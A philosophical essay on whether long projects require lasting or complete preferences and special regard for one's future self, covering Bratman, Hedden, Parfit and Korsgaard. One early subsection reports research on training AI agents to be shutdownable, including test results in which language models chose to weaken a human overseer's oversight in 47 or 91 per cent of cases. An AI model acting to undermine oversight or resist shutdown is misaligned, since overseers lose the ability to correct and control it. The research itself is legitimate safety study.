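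Both positions have some appeal. Taking the right envelope seems to throw away a thousand a year, yet she would not regret it when she opened the envelopes, because she would not prefer what was in the other one in either case. An agent with complete preferences never faces this conflict. For someone with gaps in her preferences, having an acceptable option in each state does not settle which gamble to take, so she needs a further principle. She can follow the principle behind either position without first deciding which job she prefers.

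### Artificial agents built with gaps

Some researchers are trying to build gaps into artificial agents, which gives a limited test of whether such agents can act competently. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long, so that they have no reason to resist being shut down. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button postponed the end of the game. In unfamiliar grids, agents trained by two different methods varied how long they played, and collected about 74 per cent of the coin value available in the time they had chosen. Conventionally trained agents always settled on one length in a given grid and collected 67 or 64 per cent, depending on the method. The team also trained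 a small language model and gave it 1,000 written choices in which a longer game always offered a more valuable coin. It chose the best long option 436 times and the best short one 564 times, and never picked an inferior option of either length. An agent that was merely indifferent between two lengths should start to favour the longer one when its coin becomes more valuable, so this behaviour looks more like a gap than a tie. But Cullen and colleagues define lacking a preference as choosing at random, and their results do not show that the model has preferences in any richer sense. In a separate test with 100 prompts, the model chose to influence a human overseer in a way that weakened human oversight 47 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for a conventionally trained model. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that scoring agents only against what they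 could have collected in the time they chose hides a serious drawback. If a longer game offered a thousand times as many coins, an agent of this kind would still choose the short game about half the time and get a perfect score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, and plan to test how well such agents pursue goals overall. So far, these agents have pursued a goal well once they had settled on a length, but only in very simple tasks.

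## Philosophical arguments on whether long projects require lasting preferences

An agent with gaps in her preferences can avoid losing money by choosing a plan in advance and carrying it out. This assumes that a plan she makes on Monday will still guide her on Friday. According to the lasting-preference claim, the plan can guide her on Friday only if she still prefers to carry it out. Many philosophers think a plan can guide her even if her preferences have changed or never settled what to do.

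### Preferences about the future, lasting preferences and plans

On Sunday evening, a writer prefers working on her book the next morning to staying in bed. So far she has only a present preference about the future. If she also decides to write, she has a plan, a commitment that settles what she will do and that she does not readily reconsider. She stops weighing the two options and sets her alarm. On Monday she may still prefer writing, so her preference has lasted. Or she may now prefer to stay in bed, but get up because she decided to write.

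In *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, Ferrero allows that an agent who lived for an instant could work out a plan, but it would guide her only once, when she set events in motion. A later agent might find the plan and follow it, though the first could not count on this. A long project could therefore succeed if each agent in a series formed a new preference for the next step. Similarly, a single person could write a book even if she forgot about it every night, as long as she read her notes each morning and decided to continue. She would need a suitable preference whenever there was work to do, but no single preference would have to last.

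### A project abandoned halfway

Suppose a gardener is considering building a terrace. Clearing the ground today would take 1 unit of effort, laying the slabs tomorrow would take 4, and having the terrace the day after would be worth 7 to her. Each day, she counts anything that comes later at half its value. Today she values the project at −1 − 2 + 3.5 = 0.5, so she clears the ground. The next day, she counts the effort of laying the slabs in full and values carrying on at −4 + 3.5 = −0.5, so she quits, having wasted 1 unit of effort.

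If she foresees that she will quit, she never starts. If she decides to build the terrace and keeps to her decision, she puts in effort worth 5 and gets a benefit worth 7, a net gain of 2. The table shows how she values the possible outcomes each day if she also counts past effort in full.

| Viewed from | Finishing | Quitting after a day | Never starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
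| Tomorrow | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| The day after | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Finishing the terrace looks best to the gardener today, worst tomorrow and best again the day after. Yet she always values things in the same way, counting the present in full and the future at half. A lasting attitude is therefore not enough to get the terrace built. She needs a lasting preference for finishing it, or something else that keeps her working.

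Impatience alone does not explain why she quits. Suppose she instead multiplied the value of anything in the future by the same factor d for each day of delay, which economists call exponential discounting. She would start the terrace only if −1 − 4d + 7d² were more than 0, which means that d(7d − 4) would have to be more than 1. Then 7d − 4, which is how much carrying on would seem worth to her tomorrow, would be positive, so she would also finish. Ferrero (2022) explains in *Agency and time* that even philosophers who think it rational to discount the future usually allow only exponential discounting. They object to hyperbolic discounting because, like the gardener's rule, it can reverse a person's rankings as time passes.

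The gardener could also give herself a new incentive by leaving a deposit worth 1 with a friend, which she will lose if she quits. Tomorrow, quitting will then seem worth −1 and carrying on −0.5, so she will lay the slabs because she prefers to carry on, though only because of the deposit. If she keeps to her decision without a deposit, she lays the slabs while preferring to stop. This would be a counterexample to the lasting-preference claim, if people can really act this way.

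### Bratman's planning theory

Michael Bratman developed the best-known account of how plans guide people, starting with *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as parts of plans that are usually incomplete. Suppose a woman plans on Monday to visit her sister on Saturday but hasn't yet chosen a train. Her plan means she has to work out how to get there. It also narrows her options, because she will no longer seriously consider working on Saturday. And it helps her coordinate what she does at different times. She can buy her sister a present on Wednesday because she expects to deliver it on Saturday.

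A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists the requirements that Bratman considers part of what plans are. Someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up, and has to fill in the details when the time comes. She must be able to carry out all her plans together, and they must make sense given her beliefs. Bratman regards these as demands of rationality, so a person who ignores them is a bad planner, though he does not conclude that she cannot act.

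Bratman denies that plans are just combinations of desires and beliefs. One reason is that desires can rationally conflict in ways that intentions cannot. Nora can reasonably want both her tea and her train when she knows she can have only one, but it would be irrational for her to intend to have both. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), Bratman makes the same contrast between intentions and ends, which are things a person cares about for their own sake. People often have ends that they know they cannot achieve together. A preference can't take the place of a plan either, because Nora might prefer the train and still be considering whether to take it.

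Bratman also argues from the fact that intentions control conduct, have inertia and serve as starting points for further reasoning. In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu replies that desire-belief pairs can explain all of this. On a view of this kind, the woman's intention to visit her sister might consist of wanting to go and believing that she will, and this belief would explain why she buys the present. It is less clear what would keep her to her intention if her desire weakened, unless she also wanted to keep to her decisions. Even if Sinhababu is right, a lasting plan would require only a lasting desire. She might go on wanting to visit her sister without still preferring the visit to everything else she could do on Saturday.

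Bratman's discussion of an example from Jean-Paul Sartre shows how someone might have a plan without preferring it to the alternative. A young man has to choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. He thinks the reasons for neither option outweigh the reasons for the other, and he still thinks so after deciding to stay. If he keeps changing his mind, he may have a good reason for each choice but never get far with either project. If he keeps to his decision, he could care for his mother for years without ever preferring this to fighting.

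A defender of lasting preferences could say that the young man's decision gives him a new reason to stay, and so leads him to prefer staying. Bratman agrees that he may have such a reason, because he may care about governing his own life over time. But like the job chooser, who ranked neither A nor A-plus against B, he could gain a reason to stay and still have no preference. If so, the lasting-preference claim is false as stated. The attitude that lasts is his commitment, which Bratman considers a pro-attitude but not a comparative one.

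Changing his mind would not stop the young man from being an agent, but Bratman thinks he would govern himself over time to a lesser extent. He might still keep a more general plan, such as giving due weight to his loyalties, just as a law student can switch from criminal law to tort law and keep her plan to get a degree.

To explain why this kind of self-government matters, Bratman compares a person who carries out a plan with people who act together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intentions, and they fit their detailed plans to each other. Someone who decides at noon how to handle an interview that evening intends something similar, since she expects her decision to guide her later, and in the evening she fills in the details to fit it. Unlike the painters, she can influence herself in only one direction. At noon she can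 influence what she will decide in the evening only by anticipating it, and nothing she does in the evening can change what she did at noon. But the same one-way influence holds among people who build a cathedral over several generations.

### Activities that only planners can take part in

The gardener's plan is a useful tool because it gets her a terrace she already wanted, without the need for a deposit. Ferrero (2008) argues in *What good is a diachronic will?* that settling one's future conduct also makes new kinds of activity possible.

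Ferrero contrasts his position with Edward McClennen's, who thinks that plans help us get what we want with less effort. A dieter can avoid fattening food by hiding it from herself, but keeping to a decision not to eat it gets the same result with less trouble. Bratman's early work also defended plans mainly as useful, although he added that they let us pursue complex goals that we could not otherwise achieve. Velleman, by contrast, thinks that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, and that our desire to understand ourselves gives us an extra motive to make the belief true.

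Ferrero builds up to his own view with simpler cases. A bacterium swimming towards sugar may reach the source without aiming at it. A driver compares whole routes when choosing between two highways, but then only has to stay in her lane and follow the traffic. She could forget why she chose this road and still arrive. Someone building an arch, by contrast, has to place each stone with the rest of the arch in mind, and if she stops before the keystone is in place, the arch collapses.

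Ferrero calls an activity internally unified if its stages depend on one another throughout and the agent takes each step because she understands and values the whole. His main example is a conversation in which people make claims, answer challenges and take back what they can no longer defend. If each sentence of a twelve-sentence paragraph were spoken by a different temporary self who knew nothing about the others, the result might sound like an argument, but none of those selves would have argued for anything, though whoever wrote the paragraph might have.

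Someone could object that a conversation requires memory and attention more than a decision about the future. A speaker might remember everything said so far and at each moment want to say whatever fits it best, without having settled anything in advance. Ferrero could answer that to know what fits, she has to anticipate where the argument is going. But she can anticipate this without committing herself to anything, so the example supports his view only if conversation also requires commitment. A building project is a better example, because there is usually no point in starting to build without some assurance that one will continue.

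Ferrero's account also brings back something close to a lasting preference. An activity is internally unified only if the agent expects to keep finding it worthwhile for her original reasons, or for reasons that developed rationally from them. The gardener who lays slabs only to save her deposit does not meet this condition. But Ferrero allows people to rely on their earlier decisions, as they might rely on a colleague who had already worked out what to do. So the gardener need not compare the terrace with its alternatives every day, as long as she still thinks it is worth building.

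### One preference exempt from revision

A more ambitious argument is that no one could rank anything without some lasting preference. Piper (2008), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes a man called Clyde, whose priorities all change from moment to moment. He cannot compare his present ranking with earlier ones, so he cannot tell whether it has changed. Piper allows that Clyde might have fleeting preferences, but thinks he would not know he had them. In her view, having a genuine preference means applying a rule that holds across time, so a man who ranks something highest at one moment and lowest at the next has no genuine preference about it.

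In the chapter *Nagel's Internalism*, Piper writes that minimal psychological consistency "requires only one long-term preference" whose place in a person's ranking is not open to revision at every comparison. She also insists that people can change their minds about centrally important matters and remain the same people.

A woman who always preferred tea to coffee would seem to meet this requirement, even if she abandoned every terrace she started. So even if Piper's argument succeeds, it does not show that a long project requires a preference that lasts as long as the project. It is also hard to tell whether Clyde's problem is his lack of lasting preferences or his inability to compare the present with the past. If he kept a diary of his priorities, he could see that they had changed. A brief preference can also explain an action. If Nora prefers at eleven to take the train but changes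 her mind at noon, her earlier preference still explains why she ran to the station.

### Time-slice rationality

The philosopher Brian Hedden denies that people are rationally required to keep their attitudes consistent over time. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, calls a person as she is at one time a "time-slice", and defends two claims:

- Synchronicity: what attitudes you ought to have now does not directly depend on what attitudes you have at other times.
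- Impartiality: your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times matter in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Sarah Moss has defended a similar view. Hedden's main argument uses puzzles about personal identity. In one, a teletransporter in New York destroys a woman's body and creates two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But if we know what evidence each duplicate has, we can work out what each ought to believe without resolving this disagreement. Hedden concludes that what rationality requires does not depend on who is the same person as whom. (Derek Parfit and Christine Korsgaard disagree about what such puzzles imply for concern about one's future self.) He also argues that being rational means making sense from one's own perspective, and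 that this perspective consists entirely of one's present mental state.

That paper concerns only what people ought to believe, but Hedden applied the view more widely in his book *Reasons without Persons*. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans* quotes the book's central claim that "all requirements of rationality are synchronic", meaning that each concerns only a single time. Hedden also rejected money-pump arguments in his thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), because they infer which preferences are rational from how rational agents will behave over time.

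On this view, the gardener may do nothing irrational at any point. She starts when starting looks worthwhile and quits when quitting does. She suffers what *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* calls a "diachronic misfortune", because a different series of actions would have had a better result by her own standards. Such a misfortune is not necessarily irrational.

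Time-slice rationality still leaves room for plans. If the gardener wakes up tomorrow still intending to lay the slabs, her intention is part of her present mental state and may affect what she ought to do. But if she no longer has the intention, her past decision cannot by itself make it irrational to quit. Planning theorists think this view leaves something out. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends at least one requirement that extends over time, the requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. The woman who intends to visit her sister may not be irrational to put off choosing a train on any particular day, but it is irrational for her never to choose one.

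A defender of the time-slice view could reply that by Friday night she believes she has to choose now or miss the visit, so she is already at fault by the standards of that moment. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden (2016) gives a similar answer to Podgorski, who argued that reasoning takes time and has to meet requirements that cover the whole process. Hedden says there may be such requirements, but only if they derive from more basic requirements that apply at single times.

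This dispute concerns the rational reading of the lasting-preference claim. If Hedden is right, the gardener is not irrational when her preference for finishing disappears, but she may still need some lasting state in order to finish. Something has to get her back to work the next day, whether an intention, a preference, or a memory that leads her to form a new intention or preference.

### Temptation and keeping to a plan

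Even if a plan survives until the time to act, it may be irrational to follow it against one's present preferences. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (Thoma 2017) discusses someone deciding how much of a television show to watch during a coffee break. Before the break, she prefers watching one episode to none, and none to two. After one episode, she prefers to watch a second, even though she then won't finish her work. Later she wishes she had stopped at one. If she foresees all this and expects to follow her preferences, she watches nothing, although she prefers one episode to none throughout.

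David Gauthier argued that the viewer can rationally resolve to stop after one episode and keep to her resolution. In his view, keeping a commitment can be rational if one expects one's life to go better than it would have gone without any commitment (quoted in Mintoff, 2022, *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*). The viewer passes this test even while tempted, because she still prefers one episode to none.

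Gauthier developed his argument with an example of two farmers. One helps with the other's harvest in return for a promise of help with his own, and both do better than if they had worked alone. Thoma points out that the farmers' preferences stay the same, so there is a fixed standard for judging which way of making decisions serves them best. The viewer's preferences change, so once she is tempted, the way of making decisions that best serves her present preferences is one that lets her watch a second episode. Gauthier also suggested that she might still want to resist similar temptations in the future, but she could still prefer a policy that made an exception this once.

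McClennen sees the resolution as cooperation between a person's earlier and later selves, since both prefer one episode to none. Thoma replies that if the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to cooperate. If they are the same agent, she has changed her mind, and it is unclear why she should keep an agreement with herself that she no longer wants. Bratman also rejects the idea of a bargain, because the earlier self is no longer there to respond if the later one breaks it.

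The gardener's problem is harder than the viewer's because her first day brought her only work, while the viewer has at least enjoyed an episode. Tomorrow she will prefer never having started to finishing, so on McClennen's account, her selves at different times would not agree to cooperate. The result of Gauthier's test depends on how we measure whether her life goes better. Finishing fails if we use her preferences tomorrow, but passes if we count every day equally, because she then gains 2.

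Bratman discusses someone who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that she will want more once she is there. Drinking more would break with her plan, but she seems to act against what she thinks best at the time if she stops at one. Bratman proposes that she may have the further end of governing her own life over time. If this matters enough to her, she can come to think at the party that it is best to stop at one. He distinguishes this end from a mere liking for consistency, which he doubts would be worth having. Other concerns can outweigh the end, so it will not always support keeping to a plan. Bratman explains how she can resist without losing control of herself by appealing to something she still cares about at the party, as well as to her earlier decision.

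Thoma's own solution is to judge what a person does by her underlying desires, which her preferences between options may misrepresent. If the viewer's desire to finish her work has always been stronger than her desire to watch a second episode, it is rational for her to stop, even if she now prefers to go on watching. But Thoma allows that a later preference may reflect what a person cares about better than an earlier one. She mentions Andreou's example of a woman who resolves not to have an epidural and then asks for one during labour.

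A person's underlying desires may support more than one ranking equally well. Thoma thinks that it can then be rational to follow one ranking throughout, because switching could leave the person worse off by every one of them. Suppose the gardener's desires support today's ranking and tomorrow's equally well. If she follows either one throughout, she avoids clearing the ground for nothing, because she finishes the terrace under today's ranking and never starts it under tomorrow's.

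## Philosophical arguments on special regard for one's future self

The gardener could finish her terrace by keeping to her decision or by continuing to want the terrace. Neither requires her to care about her future self. According to the future-self claim, she also needs special regard, a concern for her later self that she does not have for other people simply because they are people. Most people have some concern of this kind, but it is less clear what justifies it or whether anyone needs it to carry out a long project.

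### Parfit's challenge

Derek Parfit argued that the usual justification for special regard for one's future self is weaker than it looks. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) contrasts two views of what makes someone the same person over time. On the Simple View, being the same person is a separate fact that holds completely or not at all. On the Complex View, it consists in links between earlier and later states of body and mind, of which the mental links matter most. These mental links include remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention and keeping a trait of character.

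Such links come in degrees. An old woman may remember nothing of a certain day in her childhood, so no memory connects her directly with the girl she was then. But if each day since, she has remembered the day before, a chain of memories still joins them. Parfit calls the direct links connectedness and the chain continuity. He compares the survival of a person to that of a nation. Once we know how far the Norman Conquest changed England's people and political system, we need not also ask whether the nation survived.

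If nothing deeper than psychological connections joins a girl to the old woman she will become, she may have less reason to care about that woman. Parfit drew this conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In a passage that Brink (2010) discusses in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Parfit wrote that "I can rationally care less about my further future", because connectedness is nearly always weaker over long periods. On this view, the weaker connections justify the lower concern, not the passage of time itself. A man who expects a religious conversion next month might therefore care less about himself then than a man who expects to change little cares about himself in ten years.

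Brink rejects this conclusion, but thinks that Parfit's reasoning, if it worked, would support the stronger conclusion that a person should, not just may, care less about her later self when the grounds for caring have weakened. We could still criticise her for ruining that later self's health. But Bělohrad (2014) explains in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?* that extreme imprudence would then look like a wrong done to someone else, and so immoral rather than irrational. Viganò (2023), in *How should we treat our future selves?*, also treats prudence as a moral matter, partly because imprudent acts harm one's future self. A duty not to harm a later self resembles the duty not to harm anyone else, so it would not amount to special regard.

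The arguments so far concern the rational reading of the future-self claim. Someone with little regard for her later self might still carry out a long project, whether or not she is reasonable, as one of Parfit's own examples suggests. A young nineteenth-century Russian expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he one day begs her to, and asks her to regard the man who begs as only his later self.

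The young man has a project that lasts for years, and he carries it out by treating his later self as an obstacle. He singles out his later self because that man will own the estates. He would have had the same reason to restrain a brother who stood to inherit and wanted to keep the land. This answers a defender of the future-self claim who might reply that the young man obviously cares a great deal about who he will become.

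### The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never minds what he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He makes no mistake about the facts, because he knows the pain will be his and will hurt just as much as on any other day.

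Parfit considered this pattern of concern irrational, since the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less. Weak psychological connectedness can't justify the pattern either, because the man is as connected to himself next Tuesday as to himself next Wednesday.

But he is plainly an agent. He rearranges his appointments so that the painful ones fall on Tuesdays, which takes foresight. He could also write a book, because he still cares about the work he will do on Tuesdays, though not about what he will suffer then. If an operation on Tuesday would leave him unable to work for a month, he would have a reason to refuse it. A long project seems to require only that he care about his future self as someone who will do some of the work. Even if he were indifferent to pain on every future day, he would still have a reason to look after the hand he writes with.

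### Korsgaard's argument from acting

The best-known reply to Parfit is Christine Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989). Korsgaard supposes, for the sake of argument, that no deep fact makes you identical to the person who will occupy your body in the future. She argues that you still have practical reasons to regard that person as the same agent as you. Her argument has four steps:

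1. You have only one body to act with, so your conflicting motives have to produce a single action. Surgeons have cut the nerves between the two halves of some patients' brains, and one such man tried to hug his wife with one arm and fend her off with the other. If the two halves never came to an agreement, neither could achieve anything.
2. When you deliberate, you do not simply wait to see which desire wins. You count some considerations as reasons, so you identify with some principle or way of choosing.
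3. Most of what you choose takes time. Careers, friendships and daily habits of health make sense only over long periods, and even a trivial action reaches a little way into the future.
4. So if you guide your choices by something like a plan of life, you have to "identify with your future in order to be what you are even now".

The first two steps would be true even of someone who existed only long enough to make one decision. Korsgaard points out that a lasting body could still contain a series of agents, each united only while it acted. The step about time is meant to rule this out. A writer working on Monday is trying to write a sentence for a chapter of a book, and it is hard to say what she is doing without mentioning what she hopes to do after Monday. Korsgaard concludes that the idea of a merely present self has no clear content when we think of a person as an agent. She thinks that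 having one life to lead is what makes someone one person, whereas people usually suppose that the explanation runs the other way.

On this account, who brings about a change matters more than how large it is. A coward who chooses surgery to make himself brave can remain the same agent, however different he becomes, but a man does not remain the same agent if a mad surgeon alters his character against his will. Korsgaard calls the links a person makes through her own decisions "authorial". The young Russian's fading ideals are a difficult case for her because no surgeon interferes with him, yet he does all he can to resist the change.

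Korsgaard's conclusion applies to people only to the extent that they guide themselves by something like a plan. She concedes that if people must regard themselves as unified in order to act, so must any group that needs to act together, and she says that there are agents of different sizes. Parfit compared a person to a nation, but she thinks a state is a better comparison, because its citizens have adopted a way of settling conflicts and planning together. In her view, the human body is the basic unit of action only because of the technology we have. Thomas Nagel imagined people who, from the age of thirty, are replicated in new matter once a year. Korsgaard would count each series of replicas as one person, because it could carry out plans and keep up friendships.

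Korsgaard's argument supports regard for whoever shares a project, and one's future self is usually only one of those people. A violinist who plans a season with her quartet has to identify with the quartet for the same reason that she has to identify with the person she will be next spring. According to Bělohrad, Korsgaard accepts that such shared projects can justify extending self-concern to families and companies.

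### Objections to Korsgaard

Simon Blackburn replied in "Has Kant Refuted Parfit?" (1997). In *Ruling Passions* (1998), he attacks the idea of a self that stands above its desires, like a captain above the crew, and chooses between them. When people deliberate, they usually think about the world rather than their own desires. A writer deciding whether to cut a chapter, for example, thinks about the chapter.

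Korsgaard could reply that she says only that it is "as if" there were something over and above one's desires, and that she allows that the strongest desire may in fact win. She needs only the claim that a deliberating person treats some considerations as reasons. This seems right even if the considerations are all about the book, but it is a weaker claim and less follows from it. The writer can treat the needs of the book as reasons without yet thinking of whoever will write the remaining chapters as herself.

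Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, criticises the general strategy behind Kantian replies to Parfit. These replies hold that even if Parfit's theory of identity is true, we have practical grounds for setting it aside when we decide what to do. One reason to doubt this is that facts about identity can affect our plans. If you learned that tomorrow your body would belong to someone with none of your memories or aims, you would spend today differently.

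Korsgaard's best answer is that she lets us consider such facts but asks why they should settle what we care about. She says Parfit needs an argument to get from what a person is to how that person ought to treat her future. In the example, you change your plans because the newcomer will not carry them out, and you would have that reason whatever theory of identity you held.

Bělohrad objects more specifically that a "project team" does not include everyone who will ever occupy the same body, though he agrees that its members must be united. A carefree teenager may have no project that involves the grumpy old man he will be in sixty years. Bělohrad supports this with experiments on how people value delayed rewards, and with David Shoemaker's case of an eighty-year-old woman who deliberately disowns the values and actions of her twenty-year-old self. He also doubts the comparison with states,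 since Czechoslovakia split in 1993 although its people had shared a territory and a history. He grants that a body cannot divide in this way at any one time, but thinks that a life can divide into stages with different projects.

He also cites Galen Strawson, who reports having no significant sense that he, considered as a self, will be there in the further future. Strawson says he still has a practical concern for his future, which is at the low end of the normal range and has a biological basis. He has also written several books, so if his report is accurate, a person can carry out long projects without identifying with a distant future self in the way Korsgaard describes. But he is not a counterexample to the future-self claim, because he still has some concern for his future.

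The best reply to Bělohrad is Brink's, which compares the stages of a life to the overlapping strands of a rope. The teenager shares projects with himself at twenty-five, who shares others with himself at forty, and so on until old age, so one team is never replaced all at once by an entirely new one. But this connects the teenager to the old man only through a chain, like the chain of memories between the girl and the old woman, and Parfit doubted that such a chain was enough to justify full concern. Bělohrad's objection therefore seems to succeed against anyone who uses Korsgaard's argument to justify concern for the whole of one's life. It does not affect the future-self claim, which is only about the period that a project covers, and Bělohrad agrees that people need some kind of unity within that period.

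Schechtman (2008), in *Diversity in unity*, argues that this unity has two sides. A person has to treat her future self partly as someone else, because she will have to choose again when the time comes and may no longer want what she decided earlier. But she would not bother to influence that future self unless she also thought of it as herself. The young Russian clearly treats his later self as someone else, but it is less clear that he also identifies with that self, since he asks his wife to think that he will have ceased to exist if he loses his ideals. He still goes to great trouble to influence that self, for the sake of the peasants.

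### Two arguments that extend to everyone

In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Nagel argued that reasons hold at all times, so if you will have a reason to want milk tomorrow, you already have a reason to buy some today. On his view, you need only recognize that tomorrow is as real as today, without any special affection for your future self. Someone who ignores the reasons she will have later fails to see the present as just one time among others, a failure Nagel called dissociation.

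The argument is harder to apply when a person's values will change. Schechtman mentions Nagel's example of a wild young man who expects to be conservative and stodgy in middle age and may think of that later self as another person. It isn't obvious that he has a reason now to promote what he will value then.

Even where the argument works, it does not support special regard. As Brink explains, Nagel thinks that someone who ignores other people's reasons makes a parallel mistake, because she fails to see herself as just one person among others. If your neighbour will need milk tomorrow, that too gives you a reason to buy some. Nagel's main purpose was to defend altruism, and he discussed prudence to show that reasons can reach beyond the present self.

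Smith (2013) argues similarly in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, starting from the observation that some kinds of thing set a standard for their members. A good toaster, for example, browns bread without burning it. In Smith's view, a good agent knows the world she lives in and satisfies her desires in it, and an ideal agent fully has and exercises the capacities to do both.

An agent's capacity to satisfy her desires can conflict with her capacity to know the world. Suppose a woman wants to believe that her lost dog is alive, whether or not it is. If she fully exercised the first capacity, she would believe this even if the dog were dead, whereas if she fully exercised the second, she would believe it only if it were true. Smith proposes that an ideal agent also desires not to interfere with her own capacity for knowledge, and that this desire overrides any such wish.

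Smith then extends this proposal to the future. Someone who arranges to deceive herself tomorrow is no closer to the ideal than someone who deceives herself today. Nor is someone who wants a certain result so much that she lays traps for her future self in case she changes her mind. Smith concludes that an ideal agent wants to leave her future self free to learn about the world and satisfy her desires, and to make sure she will still be able to do both.

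One could object that the woman who lays traps may be exercising all her present capacities perfectly. The traps count against her only if an ideal agent must be ideal over a period and not just at a moment. Smith argues for this assumption in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. An agent whose earlier and later desires merely happen to agree will do what she has most reason to do at both times, but if her desires had been slightly different, she would have worked against her later self. If she also wants not to hinder her later self, her success depends less on luck. Michael Bukowski objects that Smith's arguments about the ideal agent's desires rely on indefensible premises, and *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* defends Smith against him.

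Even if Smith is right, his conclusion is about agents at their best. Someone who sabotages her future self would be a poor agent but still an agent, just as a toaster that burns the bread is still a toaster. The argument therefore supports at most the rational reading of the future-self claim.

Smith's view does not support special regard for one's future self either, because he considers it ad hoc to limit the ideal agent's desires to that self. He later argues that the ideal agent wants everyone to have these capacities and wants not to interfere with anyone's use of them. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) defends a pair of moral principles that people have to weigh against each other. Such concerns conflict in the case of the young Russian. He sets a trap for his later self, which counts against his action, but the land would help the peasants satisfy their own desires, which counts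 in favour of the action.

### Stages of a life as agents

Nagel and Smith both make it hard to say why regard for one's own future should be special. Henry Sidgwick had already asked in the nineteenth century why a person should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater future one if she need not sacrifice her happiness for someone else. Brink answers that the two sacrifices differ in who benefits. If you have a tooth filled today to prevent worse pain next year, you are compensated for the discomfort, but if you suffer for your neighbour's sake, you are compensated only if your neighbour does something for you in return. A person can therefore reasonably give equal weight to all parts of her own life without giving the same weight to other people's lives.

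This answer assumes that the person who gets the filling is the same agent as the one who benefits. Dietz (2018) questions that assumption in *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?*. Many philosophers think people extend through time much as they do through space, so one part of a person might be herself in her twenties. Hedden's time-slice view is about what rationality requires of a person at each moment, whereas Dietz asks whether longer parts could themselves be agents.

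He gives several reasons to think so. Someone exactly like you during five years of your adult life, who came into existence at the beginning of those years and vanished at the end, would surely be an agent, so it is hard to see why the corresponding part of you is not. And if you travelled back in time and met your earlier self, the two of you could play a two-player card game.

If such parts are agents, some of them never receive the compensation Brink describes. The part of you that ends this year will feel the dentist's drill but never enjoy the benefit. Dietz suggests that this may help explain why people neglect their distant future. The later a benefit comes, the fewer of the parts that exist now will still exist to enjoy it.

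Brink replies that once we divide a person into parts, there is no good reason to stop before momentary slices, which are too brief to act or to be compensated. Longer parts overlap, so indefinitely many of them are present at any moment, and we cannot say which one has made the sacrifice. He thinks the present self acts on behalf of the whole person, as officials act on behalf of a nation. Dietz agrees that momentary slices could not deliberate, but does not think this rules out longer parts. He also acknowledges Eric Olson's point that if you and your present parts all have the same thoughts and evidence, it is unclear how you could tell whether you are the whole person or one of the parts.

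This dispute affects how we should describe a long project. If year-long parts of a person are agents, a book that takes ten years is the joint work of several agents, most of whom have no prospect of seeing it finished. If only whole persons are agents, the writer herself will be there to finish it. But people also work together on projects that none of them will live to see completed.

### Handing a project on

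The relay objection to the future-self claim is that a long project needs someone to continue it, but this need not be the person who began it. The objection is based on two cases. In the first, a mason who lays the foundations of a cathedral at sixty does not expect to see the roof. Her work will probably be wasted unless others continue it, so she needs some assurance that they will, but she doesn't need to be one of them. In the second, which Bělohrad describes, a man intends to build a nuclear fusion machine, but his son may have to finish it from his instructions. On Parfit's view, it would not matter that someone else completed the machine.

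An example from Dietz shows why assurance matters. An agent chooses between A and B now, and again later. Choosing B both times gives the best result, choosing A both times the second best, and mixing them a bad one. She should choose B now only if B will follow, so she needs to predict the later choice. The reasoning is the same whether she or someone else will make that choice.

Korsgaard could reply that the generations of builders together form one large agent, with which each mason identifies. That may be true, but then the mason's regard for her successors resembles her regard for her later self. Another reply is that the mason worked on the foundations for years, so she relied on herself every night to come back the next morning. But she might have relied on herself only as she relies on her successors, by expecting a competent person to turn up.

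The relay objection is less convincing for projects that only one person can complete. A woman who wants to learn the cello can't ask a colleague to practise for her, because she wants to play it herself. She has to care whether her later self practises, though she doesn't care in the same way whether strangers do. The same is true of someone who wants to bring up her own child. These projects require a concern about one's future self, but only because of what the person wants to achieve. The concern may also be narrow, since the woman learning the cello could want very much to play well at fifty and give no thought to whether she will be happy.

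In "The Importance of Being Identical" (1976), John Perry proposed that we care about our future selves largely because they are likely to carry on our projects. His account applies to both kinds of project. Suppose a researcher has a project worth 100 to her. She has to leave it either to her future self or to a colleague, and has one hour today to prepare whoever will take over.

| Who takes over | Chance of finishing without the hour | Chance with the hour | Gain from the hour |
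|---|---|---|---|
| Her future self | 0.5 | 0.9 | 40 |
| Her colleague | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10 |

The hour raises her own chance of finishing the project by 0.4 and her colleague's by only 0.1, perhaps because she can follow her own hurried notes and he can't. Spending it on her future self is therefore worth 40, and spending it on her colleague is worth 10. She should prepare her future self, even if she cares only about the project. If her colleague were more reliable, and the hour raised his chance to 0.9 and hers to 0.6, the gains would be reversed and she should prepare him.

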